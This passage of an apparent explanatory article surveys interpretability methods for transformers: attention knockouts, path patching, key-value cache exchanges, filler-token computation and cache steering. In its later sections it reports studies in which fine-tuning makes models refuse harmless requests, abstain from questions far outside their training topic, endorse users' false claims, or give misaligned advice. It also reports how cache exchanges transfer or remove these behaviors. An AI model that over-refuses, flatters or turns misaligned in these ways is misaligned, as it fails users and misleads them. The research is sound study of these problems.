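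In the two-position example, blocking the first position leaves the head with a weight of 1 on the value −1, so its output falls from 1.7 to −1. Deleting the first term without letting the softmax redistribute its weight would give −0.1. A knockout therefore removes one position's contribution and increases the weight on the others, and either change can cause a drop in performance.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues applied this to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last position in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J, because information can still pass through neighboring layers if only one is blocked.

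Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which state the relation, cut it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in lower layers. So the last position takes in the relation first and the information it needs from the subject later.

They then examined what information is available to the last position at the subject. Under the logit lens, the vector at the last subject token gave high scores to many related words, such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" for "Iron Man". Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that token reduced the share of related words among the top 50 by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

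In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the predicted word ranked first in the attention output of at least one layer, but it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. The heads must therefore do more than copy the vector, and $W_{OV}$ brings out one of its many attributes. When the heads received an earlier, less developed version of the subject's vector, the rate at which attention produced the predicted word fell by up to half.

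On this evidence, the cache at the subject's last token holds a broad description of the subject, which the model prepares before it has read the question. Both where the model looks and what it finds there matter, but the experiment doesn't separate keys from values, because blocking a position removes both. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may already have passed between the two positions in layers below the blocked window.

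Their account of which parts build the subject's vector doesn't hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs do, though still at the last subject token.

### Heads that redirect later heads

The clearest case of a model changing where it looks is how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model gives it a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

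Path patching copies a head's output only along chosen routes. To test whether head A affects head B through B's query, a researcher computes the query B would have if A's output came from the donor run, letting the MLPs between A and B respond to the change but holding all other heads fixed. The researcher then runs the target with only that query replaced and lets everything above B compute normally. An ordinary patch of A would also affect B's keys and values and every other head above A.

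Wang and colleagues used donor prompts with three unrelated names and worked backward from the prediction. They found that a few heads near the top, which they call name movers, affect the prediction directly. At the last position, these heads put an average of 59% of their attention weight on "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. Path patching into their queries identified four earlier heads. Replacing those four heads' contribution to the queries with the donor's made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The name movers' values were unchanged, so the four heads act by changing where the name movers attend.

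The four heads get their information from the second "John", where other heads have detected that the name is repeated and recorded where it first occurred. To find out what this record contains, the researchers varied the name and its position separately. Altering the position signal reduced the model's preference for "Mary" at least 88% as much as patching the four heads did. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the heads. The record is mostly the position of the first "John", which the name movers use to avoid attending to it.

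The attention account is right about the last step, since the choice between the two names depends on the name movers' attention pattern. But the pointer reaches the last position as content, through the values that the four heads read at the second "John". That information then enters the query of a later head and determines where that head looks.

The circuit explains only part of the model's behavior. With all other heads replaced by their average outputs, the 26 heads kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But when Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps almost as large as the original preference. They also left the MLPs intact throughout.

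Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, with small differences. About 78% of the most important heads also took part in a task that looks unrelated, naming the color of one object from a list of colored objects. In that task, a different group of heads directs the attention of the name movers' counterparts toward certain positions rather than away from them. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, roughly the rate for guessing among the three colors. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left accuracy at about 50%.

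### When nothing happens after a patch

Wang and colleagues also removed all the name movers at once. The preference for the right name fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behavior to disappear. Other heads, which normally contribute little, took over the copying. The researchers guess that this comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

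Backup heads make negative results hard to interpret. When a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information may have been in both the patched vector and somewhere else, or another part of the model may have compensated. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining these methods to non-experts, overstates the result by describing an unchanged output as a sign that the information was elsewhere. Path patching avoids some of this ambiguity by measuring a head's direct effect before later heads can respond.

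Zhang and Nanda tested how much of the circuit a researcher would find by patching whole head outputs one at a time. The method detected at most one of the three name movers, whether they measured probability or the difference in score between the two names. The result also depended on how they altered the target prompt. When they used noise, one early head that helps detect the repeated name seemed to harm performance. Its attention patterns showed that this happened because the head largely stopped attending to the name's first occurrence once its input was noisy.

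The choice of metric also affects what a patching experiment can detect. If the correct answer has a probability of 1% in the target run, a harmful component can lower it by at most one percentage point, so the experiment will probably miss that component. The difference between the scores of the correct and the wrong answer has no such lower limit, so Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring this difference instead of probability. They also recommend using real replacement words instead of noise.

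### Keys, queries and values one by one

Recent studies apply the separation in the worked example directly to large models. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examines a model that reads images as well as text. To test what a head's pattern contributes, it combines the target's query with the donor's keys for the image, recomputes the head's scores, and leaves the values alone. To test the values, it keeps the target's weights and computes

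$$\sum_j a_j\, v'_j$$

with values $v'_j$ from the donor. Four query heads in this model share each set of keys, so overwriting the keys in the cache would have changed what all four look for. The researchers avoid this by recomputing the scores of one head only. They choose heads by testing all 1,152 of them on one set of examples, and compare them with random heads from the same layers.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) shows why a visible shift in attention can mislead. In one condition, the weight that the selected heads put on the relevant part of the prompt rose by 0.42 between the two kinds of text compared, which would look like the explanation on a heat map. But copying the attention pattern alone gave a recovery score of 0.35, while copying only what the heads wrote gave 0.88. The content also mattered more in two other conditions, and in a fourth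 both patches had substantial effects. According to the study, the two scores are not separate shares of the effect, which is consistent with the third term in the formula above.

Another approach disables a head's selection but keeps its ability to move content. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) sets $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero in heads that seem to help two small Pythia models identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word. All scores are then zero, so the head averages the values at every position it can attend to. In the two-position example, it would output 0.5. As a second test, the paper restores the two matrices to their state at the first step of training. It uses less specialized heads from the same layer as controls. Removing a head completely would have tested its selection and content together.

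These experiments also guard against reading too much into a sharp attention pattern. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. It compares two heads in the lowest layer that concentrate their attention equally strongly, with an entropy of 0.22 on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. Removing one had a large effect, but removing the other had almost none. For the head that mattered, removal had its largest effect in the lowest layer, while copying its values from another run had its largest effect in layer 6, so a location found with one kind of intervention may not carry over to another.

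In their banana experiment, Kamath and colleagues changed only what entered the heads' queries, so the result is much better evidence for the attention account than changing the heads' whole output would have been.

### Results that arrive too late

Most of these patches copy a vector to the same layer it came from, although Geva and colleagues also fed early versions of the subject's vector to higher layers. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) copied vectors to a lower layer of the same run to test whether a model can have a result and still be unable to use it. One of their prompts was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires the model to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono.

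The researchers studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, looking first for the intermediate name. They decoded each vector by inserting it into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. This produced the intermediate name from the vector at "Imagine" in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer appeared at the last position, in later layers. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate name first appeared around layer 8 and the answer around layer 17. Knockouts and decoding together indicated that information about the intermediate name passes between the two positions mostly in the middle layers.

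They then collected questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each of the two steps correctly when asked separately. For each question, they saved the residual vector from a higher layer, either at "Imagine" or at the last position, and reran the prompt with this vector in place of the one at a lower layer. This gives the lower layers a result that normally appears only after they have finished. This replacement corrected 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position.

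The 66% figure comes from the smaller Pythia model, which had 202 wrong answers. A question counts as corrected if any combination of source and destination layer works, and with 32 layers there are nearly 500 combinations to try. The figure therefore measures how often a suitable rerun exists, and some successes may be luck. Biran and colleagues say this isn't a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose. They also report that the intermediate name tends to appear later when the model fails, but in their averages this holds for only four of the six models.

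Even so, many successful reruns are hard to explain if the model lacked the facts. The copied vector comes from the same prompt, so it adds no new information. The rerun changes the order of processing, so layers that contain useful knowledge can process a result they would otherwise never receive.

Reruns at the two positions fix different problems. Copying a vector to a lower layer at "Imagine" also changes that position's keys and values in the layers above, so the last position can read "John Lennon" from a lower layer and has more layers left for the second step. A rerun at the last position lets the model try again to look up the spouse. This worked slightly more often than a rerun at "Imagine" in the four LLaMA models, and less often in the two Pythia models. A result can therefore come too late for other positions to read it, or too late for the remaining layers at its own position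 to use it. In both cases, a decoder would recover the right name from the residual stream even though the model goes on to give the wrong answer.

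## What happens when only the key-value cache is exchanged?

A patched residual vector can affect the answer through the remaining layers at its own position, or through the keys and values that later positions read from it. To test only what later positions read, researchers leave the residual vectors alone and exchange the cache. They process a donor text and a target text, replace the target's stored keys and values at a set of positions $P$ in every layer, and let the target continue. At a later position $i$, each head then computes

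$$\text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \in P} a^*_{i,j}\, v'_j + \sum_{j \notin P} a^*_{i,j}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

where $v'_j$ are the donor's values. The weights $a^*_{i,j}$ come from the head's own query, the donor's keys at the exchanged positions and the target's keys everywhere else.

The exchange doesn't change the new position's queries in the bottom layer. In higher layers, they can differ, but only because heads in lower layers have already read donor entries. Loos and Eberle (2026) point out in *KV-Cache Patching* that earlier positions in a transformer influence later ones only through keys and values, so the exchange isolates the effect of how the model processed the earlier tokens. If the donor and target are the same run, the exchange has no effect.

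The one-head transformer with the tokens A, B and C gives a small example of the effect. When another C follows "A C", the output at that C is 1/3. If a researcher replaces the cache entry at position 1 with the one from "B C", the output becomes −1/3, even though the visible text still begins with A.

Exchanging caches only makes sense if their token positions line up. Many models encode word order by rotating each key, but not each value, by an angle that depends on its position, so the same key would be different ten tokens later. *KVCOMM* (2025) describes a system for sharing caches between language model agents that corrects for this rotation before comparing two caches. It reports that the difference due to rotation can be orders of magnitude larger than the difference due to context.

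Entries that the model computed after the exchanged positions also need attention. If the researcher doesn't recompute them, they still reflect the old content.

### Working over a row of dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) exchanged caches at positions where the visible text is meaningless. They placed filler, such as a row of dots or a counting sequence, between a question and the label "Answer:", and told the model to reply with only the answer. Their main models were DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion).

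A filler dot carries no information about the question, but it adds a column to the grid of positions and layers. In that column the model can look up a fact or do part of a calculation, and later columns can read the result from the cache. Filler allows more parallel computation but doesn't add depth, because each layer can use only results from the layers below it.

The table shows accuracy without filler and with a helpful amount of it:

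| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | One variable is 50, another is twice that minus 21; what is twice the second minus 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

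Kimi K2 got an easier version of the equations. DeepSeek's net gain on two-fact addition is small even though adding counting filler corrected its answers to 135 of 1,500 questions, so the filler must also have turned many right answers wrong.

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet helped about equally on one-fact addition, while scrambled sequences did about ten points worse. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is consistent with the causal mask preventing those positions from reading the question. Qwen 3 480B, a similarly large model, improved slightly on letter positions and not at all on addition. But filler did help Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing. When Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning and had it produce 25 counting tokens itself, its accuracy on equations rose from 29% to 46%.

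DeepSeek's attention patterns on one-fact addition give a first indication of how the filler is involved. The position that produces the answer puts 70 to 90% of its attention on the instructions and worked examples, with or without filler. In layer 40, it puts 15.8% of its attention on the question without filler but only 3 to 4% with filler, while 100 dots receive 18%. The filler positions attend to the question, and later filler positions also attend to earlier ones. This looks as if information passes from the question through the filler to the answer, but the attention pattern alone doesn't establish that, because the dots could also serve as attention sinks.

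The logit lens showed intermediate results at the filler positions. In two-fact addition over ten dots, the first atomic number appears mainly at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answers wrongly, both atomic numbers are still there but the sum is missing, so it has looked up the facts and failed to add them. In the equations, the intermediate values appear in the same order through the layers as in a run without filler, but spread over more positions. When the model instead writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

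Brauer and colleagues also wanted to recover these values without knowing the right answer. For each question, they collected the tokens that the logit lens favored at the filler positions, subtracted the average over all questions, and kept the 50 strongest. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what the model had been thinking about. Its two best guesses included the correct values in 82 to 94% of cases, depending on the task and the model. Some of this success comes from the judge's general knowledge, since it can work out an atomic number from an element's name on the list. When they kept only the numbers in DeepSeek's lists for two-fact addition, the success rate fell from 82% to 36%, about the same as without a judge. On the equations, where names don't help, the two strongest number tokens included the correct value in 82% of cases without a judge.

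### What a rank shift means

Exchanging the cache tests whether the model uses the keys and values stored at the filler positions. For one-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues used a compressed version of DeepSeek V3 and 500 pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts. They copied the keys and values at only the filler positions from one question in each pair, the donor, into the other. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens. For 409 pairs of equation problems, it rose from rank 236 to rank 15.

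The donor's specific answer became much more likely, and since the dots look the same in both runs, only the stored vectors can account for this. The filler positions therefore do more than provide a general benefit, such as a pause.

Yet the model gave the donor's answer in only 13% of the one-fact cases and 6.4% of the equation cases. An answer's rank depends on how many tokens have a higher logit, not by how much. If the target's answer leads the donor's by 7 logits before the exchange and by 2 afterwards, the donor's answer may move past dozens of other numbers in rank, but the target's answer is still $e^2$, or about seven, times as probable.

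Several things could explain why the model still favors the target's answer. The target's question is still in the cache, and the answer position still attends to it. DeepSeek also solves 54% of the one-fact questions without filler, so it doesn't depend on the filler for every answer. Full swaps were more common, at 22%, when the donor had been right and the target wrong. Brauer and colleagues also processed both prompts completely before exchanging the caches, so tokens of the label "Answer:" may have kept keys and values that reflect the target's original filler.

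In the equation problems, the exchange changed the answer in 34.7% of cases, but about four out of five of those changes gave a number that was neither the donor's nor the target's. The model seems to have combined material from two incompatible calculations. This is good evidence that the model uses the filler entries and that they don't determine the answer alone. To estimate how much of the calculation happens over the filler, one would also have to exchange the entries for the question and compare the effects, because neither the rank shift nor the swap rate measures that share.

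A finer version of the experiment tests how much of the exchange's effect comes from the positions where the logit lens decodes a number. In two-fact addition with 50 dots, the filler covers 53 positions, and the logit lens often finds the first atomic number at 12 of them. Brauer and colleagues chose pairs that differed only in this number. Exchanging all 53 positions moved the donor's answer up by 70 ranks, and exchanging only the 12 moved it up by 65. Exchanging the other 41 moved it by only 12 ranks and never produced a full swap. For the second atomic number, exchanging 16 positions produced 49 of the 58 ranks.

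The study needs all three accounts because attention analysis suggests the route, decoding identifies what the vectors along it contain, and the exchange confirms that the answer depends on those vectors. The exchange doesn't separate keys from values, so the donor's entries might change which positions the answer position attends to as well as what information it gets from them.

### Exchanging caches between two models

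Loos and Eberle had two models read the same text, whereas the filler experiment has one model read two texts. One was a base model that already follows instructions, and the other was a copy fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow set of examples. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to each. The two models share a tokenizer and an architecture, so a cache from one fits the other.

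Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to answer every English question in German. The model might process the question as before and choose different words when it answers, or it might process the question differently and store something in its key-value cache that leads to a German answer. Loos and Eberle distinguished these possibilities by having the base model generate from the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model from the base model's cache.

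They did this with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks:

- Four response conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and showing reasoning steps when the prompt asks for the number alone.
- Four dispositions: endorsing users' false claims (sycophancy), and three kinds of misalignment, which came from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.
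- Four capabilities: converting shipping records to a house style of the JSON data format, parsing requests into a formal notation, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words phonetically.

The cache exchange had three levels of coverage. The smallest included all prompt tokens except the last, the next included the whole prompt, and the largest also included the answer tokens as the target model generated them. At the largest level, both models process every new token. The target chooses the token, and the donor's keys and values for it then go into the cache. Each reported rate comes from at least 860 answers.

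The conventions mostly transferred with the cache. The base model, with its weights unchanged, answered in German or refused harmless requests when it generated from the fine-tuned model's cache entries. Lowercase writing on Qwen2.5 transferred only partially, at about 48%. Most dispositions also transferred once the exchange covered at least the whole prompt. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of general questions. The base model gave no misaligned answers with its own cache, but did so on 4.8% of questions with the fine-tuned model's cache at every position. Fine-tuned models mostly lost these behaviors when they generated from the base model's cache.

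The capabilities generally stayed with the weights. The base model couldn't produce the required records or parses from the fine-tuned model's cache, although phonetic transcription transferred in part. The fine-tuned model usually kept its capabilities when it read the base model's cache entries for the prompt. It lost the two structured formats with the largest exchange, but the parsing result is hard to interpret because 17% to 41% of answers had collapsed into endless repetition.

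Loos and Eberle sort the results by whether the fine-tuned model's cache is enough to produce the behavior in the base model, and whether the fine-tuned model needs its own cache to show it:

| | Fine-tuned model needs its own cache | Fine-tuned model manages without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache is enough for the base model** | German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, sycophancy, reasoning steps (Qwen models) | Reasoning steps (Llama) |
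| **Cache isn't enough** | Misalignment on Qwen if the exchange omits the last prompt token | JSON records, parsing, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

In the upper left cell, the change in behavior comes from how the model processed the prompt. In the lower right, it comes from the weights that generate the answer. In the upper right, either is enough to produce the change, and in the lower left the change requires both.

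The division between conventions and capabilities fits what the base model can already do. It can write German and refuse requests, so the cache only has to trigger those abilities. The parsing task uses 117 intents and 77 slot labels that appear only in the training data, never in a prompt, so the cache would have to convey the whole notation to a model that had never learned it. Loos and Eberle take their result to be about what ordinary fine-tuning leads a model to store in the cache, not about the limits of what a cache can hold. They cite other work in which researchers trained cache entries directly and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

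### Positions that are the same in every conversation

To find out which entries matter, Loos and Eberle extended the exchange one token at a time. After the first $k$ positions, they compared the target's predictions with those of both unmodified models:

$$s(k) = \frac{D_{\text{base}}(k)}{D_{\text{base}}(k) + D_{\text{tuned}}(k)}$$

Here $D_{\text{base}}$ and $D_{\text{tuned}}$ are the average KL divergences from the target's predictions to those of the base model and the fine-tuned model, respectively. A score of 0 means the target predicts like the base model, and 1 means it predicts like the fine-tuned one. The score can also change if the target's predictions drift away from both models, so it is a rougher guide than the behavior itself.

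The score rose in jumps. On Qwen2.5, many of the conventions and two kinds of misalignment shifted considerably during the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The user's message usually added little. The score jumped again at the chat-template tokens, which mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and most of all at the last token of the prompt. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests, and almost the whole shift for conventions and dispositions happened in the template tokens after the user's message.

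These tokens are identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can lead a model to encode a behavior at the few positions that are always present, which then affect whatever it generates. The last prompt token has an additional advantage because its column can draw on the entire prompt. This also explains why misalignment differs so much between the two smaller levels of coverage, even though they are only one token apart.

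The result also depends on the learning rate. When Qwen2.5 was fine-tuned to answer in German at the standard rate of $10^{-5}$, none of its answers were in German when it used the base model's cache. At ten times that rate, 64% were still in German, and at twenty times, 86%. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, followed a similar curve at learning rates about eight times lower. At the highest rate tested, $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$, the fully fine-tuned model answered in German almost every time, but the base model did so only 21% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache.

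So a behavior doesn't have a fixed place in the table. With gentle training, the easiest thing to change may be what the model stores about the prompt, while stronger training also changes how it generates words. The capabilities remained hard to transfer at every learning rate tested, apart from the partial success with transcription. The models have at most 8 billion parameters, so it is an open question whether larger ones divide the work the same way.

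### How narrow training spreads through the prompt

The misalignment tasks are examples of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and others discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it then gave malicious answers to prompts that had nothing to do with code (recounted in Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*).

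Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* that template tokens help the behavior spread. Questions about medicine and history have different words but the same template around them. If training attaches a behavior to the template, the behavior will also appear with questions from other fields.

Loos and Eberle report that Zhao and colleagues gave misaligned models the base model's cache at all positions before the user's question, and the models became aligned again. After the same exchange, a model that had learned to answer tersely wrote long answers. The cache at those positions can't contain anything about the question, so part of the bad behavior must be in place before the model reads it.

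This places the effect earlier than Loos and Eberle found for Qwen3.5, where nearly all of it occurs after the question. The two findings are compatible if the location depends on the model and its template. Without a system prompt, a model has few fixed tokens before the question in which to store anything.

Zhao and colleagues also added a penalty during fine-tuning for moving the keys and values at template positions away from the base model's. The project page, *The Piggyback Hypothesis*, gives results for three harmless behaviors. A model trained to abstain from legal questions also abstained from 68% of questions on other topics after ordinary fine-tuning. With the penalty, this fell to 20%, and the model still abstained from all the legal questions. Unwanted use of a medical search tool fell from 52% to 29%, and unwanted refusals fell from 91% to 47%. The template positions therefore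 carry a good part of the spread of these behaviors to other prompts, though a sizable part remained despite the penalty.

Exchanging the cache can remove good behavior as well as bad. Loos and Eberle cite a study in which Lin and others had instruction-tuned models generate from the caches of their base models. Most of the models became more harmful, and the reused values mattered more than the reused keys.

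### Changing one fact in a stored prompt

Developers who run AI agents often reuse the cache for long instructions, and would like to change a single detail without reprocessing everything after it. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) examines why this fails. In a typical prompt, a rule allows the model to cancel an order only if its status is "pending". Changing the status to "shipped" should change the decision from "cancel" to "deny".

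Li, who works at the company Pine AI, replaced only the keys and values at the status word and left the rest of the cache as it was. To measure the effect, write $m$ for the model's preference for the new decision after the edit, $m_{\text{old}}$ for its preference with the old cache, and $m_{\text{new}}$ for its preference after processing the corrected prompt from scratch:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m - m_{\text{old}}}{m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}}}$$

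Recovery was −0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.005 on Gemma-2-9B, so the edit had almost no effect on the decision, even though the correct word was in the cache and the model could attend to it. Recomputing everything after the status word as well brought recovery to 1, but this was guaranteed because the resulting cache is the one a fresh run would produce.

Li's explanation is that the model has already combined the rule with the status and stored the conclusion at later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. According to the abstract, the status word itself accounts for under 1% of the decision, but this isn't true of every model tested. Recovery was 0.137 on Mistral-7B, and 0.55 on Llama-3.1-70B when the changed fact was part of a separately prepared block of text.

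To test whether the later tokens' entries contain only copies of the old status, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule to reverse the decision. Exchanging the changed word's cache entry had no effect, but exchanging the later tokens' entries reversed the decision, so those entries must contain more than the status. They could still contain a copy of the changed word, which the model combines with the status only when it decides.

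On Qwen and Llama models, exchanging the cache entries at the eight most influential later positions recovered 74 to 79% of the decision, while exchanging eight random ones recovered at most 3.5%. On the other two model families, the most influential positions recovered 95% and random ones 48%, so the conclusion seems more widely distributed there. Li also made a model contradict the status in its own prompt by inserting cache entries from a run with the opposite conclusion.

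The edit at the status word does work if the model reasons in writing before it decides. On Qwen3-8B, this raised recovery from 0 to 1. As it reasons, the model attends to the status again and produces new tokens that reflect the correct value. Adding a one-line correction at the end of the prompt also works, without changing existing cache entries.

Li also moved whole blocks of text between caches. A program can process a set of instructions once, in isolation, then rotate the keys to fit their new positions and insert the block into another prompt. Across twelve models, the resulting next-token scores had cosine similarities of between 0.90 and 0.999 with those from processing the full prompt. But a block processed in isolation contains nothing that depends on other blocks. In one test, a decision required two linked facts, where one named a setting and the other specified it. When both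 facts were in the same block, the decision matched that of a full run 76% of the time. When they were in separate blocks, agreement fell to 46%. Splitting two independent facts lowered agreement by only four percentage points. So some of what the model normally stores at a token comes from relating it to earlier ones, and later positions don't fully make up for the loss. The tests are mostly artificial decision tasks, and the preprint has a single author.

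### Steering through one position

All of these exchanges use entries that a model computed from some text. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, instead add a fixed vector to the entries at the end of the prompt. They collect pairs of prompts in which the worked examples either show their reasoning or give only the answer. The average differences in keys and values between the two kinds of prompt give a pair of steering vectors, $S_l^k$ and $S_l^v$, for each layer $l$. After the model has read a new question, they change one position's entries once:

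$$k_l^* = k_l + c^k S_l^k, \qquad v_l^* = v_l + c^v S_l^v$$

The numbers $c^k$ and $c^v$ set the strength of the change. The column at the final prompt position produces the first word of the answer, so changing its cache entries afterwards would not affect that word. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a line break, to the prompt and start the answer from there.

The more common method, activation steering, adds a vector to the residual stream, usually at every new token. The change passes through all higher layers and into later positions, and the effects can build up until the text degenerates. A cached entry goes through no further layers at its own position, so researchers can change the entries in every layer without one change altering the next at that position.

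This single change affected the form of the whole answer. Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 297 tokens, compared with 156 without the change and 175 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. In a test with a very small model and 20 questions, vectors made from different styles of reasoning produced numbered steps or a causal chain in 95% of answers, analogies in 90%, and a format with bracketed labels in only 15%.

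The effect on accuracy was modest. On school mathematics, the steered models scored less than 1.5 points above or below the unsteered ones when they always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, five of the six steered models scored slightly worse. Llama-3.1-70B gained 4.6 points on a set of difficult science questions, as much as it gained from an instruction to think step by step. The experiments are better evidence that the cache can carry a style of answering than that it can carry skill. This agrees with Loos and Eberle's division between conventions and capabilities.

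In the one model where Belitsky and colleagues varied the strength of the key vector, accuracy changed little, even when the strength was zero. Accuracy barely responded to the strength of the value vector either, so the test isn't sensitive enough to tell whether steering works by adding content through the values, without needing to redirect attention.

### The reply from the residual-stream side

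*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), the KV-Direct paper, argues for the residual-stream account. That account is consistent with all of these results, because keys and values are projections of residual vectors. On this view, exchanging the cache reveals which positions matter but doesn't reveal a store of information separate from the stream.

The reply is correct for exchanges within one model. Brauer and colleagues could have rebuilt the donor's cache entries from its residual vectors at the dots, with the same outcome except for rounding.

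Exchanges between a base model and its fine-tuned copy are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning also changes the projection matrices. Let $x$ be a residual vector of the fine-tuned model and $W_K'$ its altered key matrix. The exchange gives the base model the key $x W_K'$. If a researcher moved the residual vector instead, the base model would compute $x W_K$. The two keys differ by $x(W_K' - W_K)$ because the weights changed. Loos and Eberle's exchange transfers both changes together, so it can't show whether German answers depend on altered residual vectors, altered projections or both. Projecting the fine-tuned model's residual vectors with the base model's matrices would separate the two effects. Some evidence suggests that the residual vectors matter for misalignment. Loos and Eberle cite work by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who copied a base model's residual vectors at the prompt positions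 into a misaligned copy and reduced the misalignment, most strongly in the lower layers.

Cache steering is an exception to the claim that the cache is redundant. Belitsky and colleagues add steering vectors to the cache, after which its entries can no longer be computed from the text alone. A program that discarded the cache and rebuilt it from the tokens, or from residual vectors saved before the change, would produce an unsteered answer.

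## Does a model store conclusions at earlier tokens or work them out when needed?

In Li's prompts about canceling an order, the model apparently combined the rule with the order's status early and stored the conclusion at later tokens. A model could instead leave both facts where they are and combine them only when a question arrives.

Storing a conclusion early leaves more layers for working out what follows from it. This matters because two-step questions can fail when the model computes the first result in too late a layer. But a text supports far more conclusions than anyone will ask about, and the model processes most of the text before it reaches the question, so the question can't affect which conclusions it stores there.

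### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training scores a model on each next token separately, so it isn't obvious why the model should prepare anything for later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, named two possible explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help with the next token but will help further on. With breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token are also the ones that later positions need, so the model does no extra work for the future. (Both terms concern why the information is there, not whether it is a finished conclusion. A model can also pre-cache raw material.)

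Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's weights as position $i$ uses them. All positions share the same weights, but one can calculate separately how each use of them affects the loss. The training signal then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The first sum improves each position's own prediction, and the second makes each position more useful to later ones. Wu and colleagues deleted the second sum and called the resulting method myopic training. Later positions still learn to read the keys and values of earlier ones, but training no longer adjusts the earlier computation to help later positions. The myopia gap, the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

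The first test used a task designed to require preparation. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and the result of a coin flip. On tails it only has to repeat $x_n$. On heads it has to output $\sin(10x_{n-1}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10})$. The easy solution is for each position to compute the sine of its own number in the first layer, although that position has no immediate use for it. Attention in the second layer then only has to add up ten values. Linear probes indicated that ordinary models did this, even when the coin was so biased that only about one sine in ten was ever needed. Myopic models barely learned the task. Their loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 0.096 or less for ordinary models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

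Ordinary text seems to require much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. It reached a loss of 3.28 with standard training and 3.40 with myopic training. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so a difference of 0.12 means that the model with standard training gave the correct token about 13% more probability. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context.

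They also trained a GPT-2 that gets its information about earlier tokens from a frozen ordinary model and only has to predict the next token. Its loss was just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

Passages of 64 tokens leave few later tokens to prepare for, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. In Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. But these models had gone through ordinary pretraining before the myopic training began, so the gap may partly reflect how well each model could adapt to the new rule on the same amount of text.

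### Features with no use at their own position

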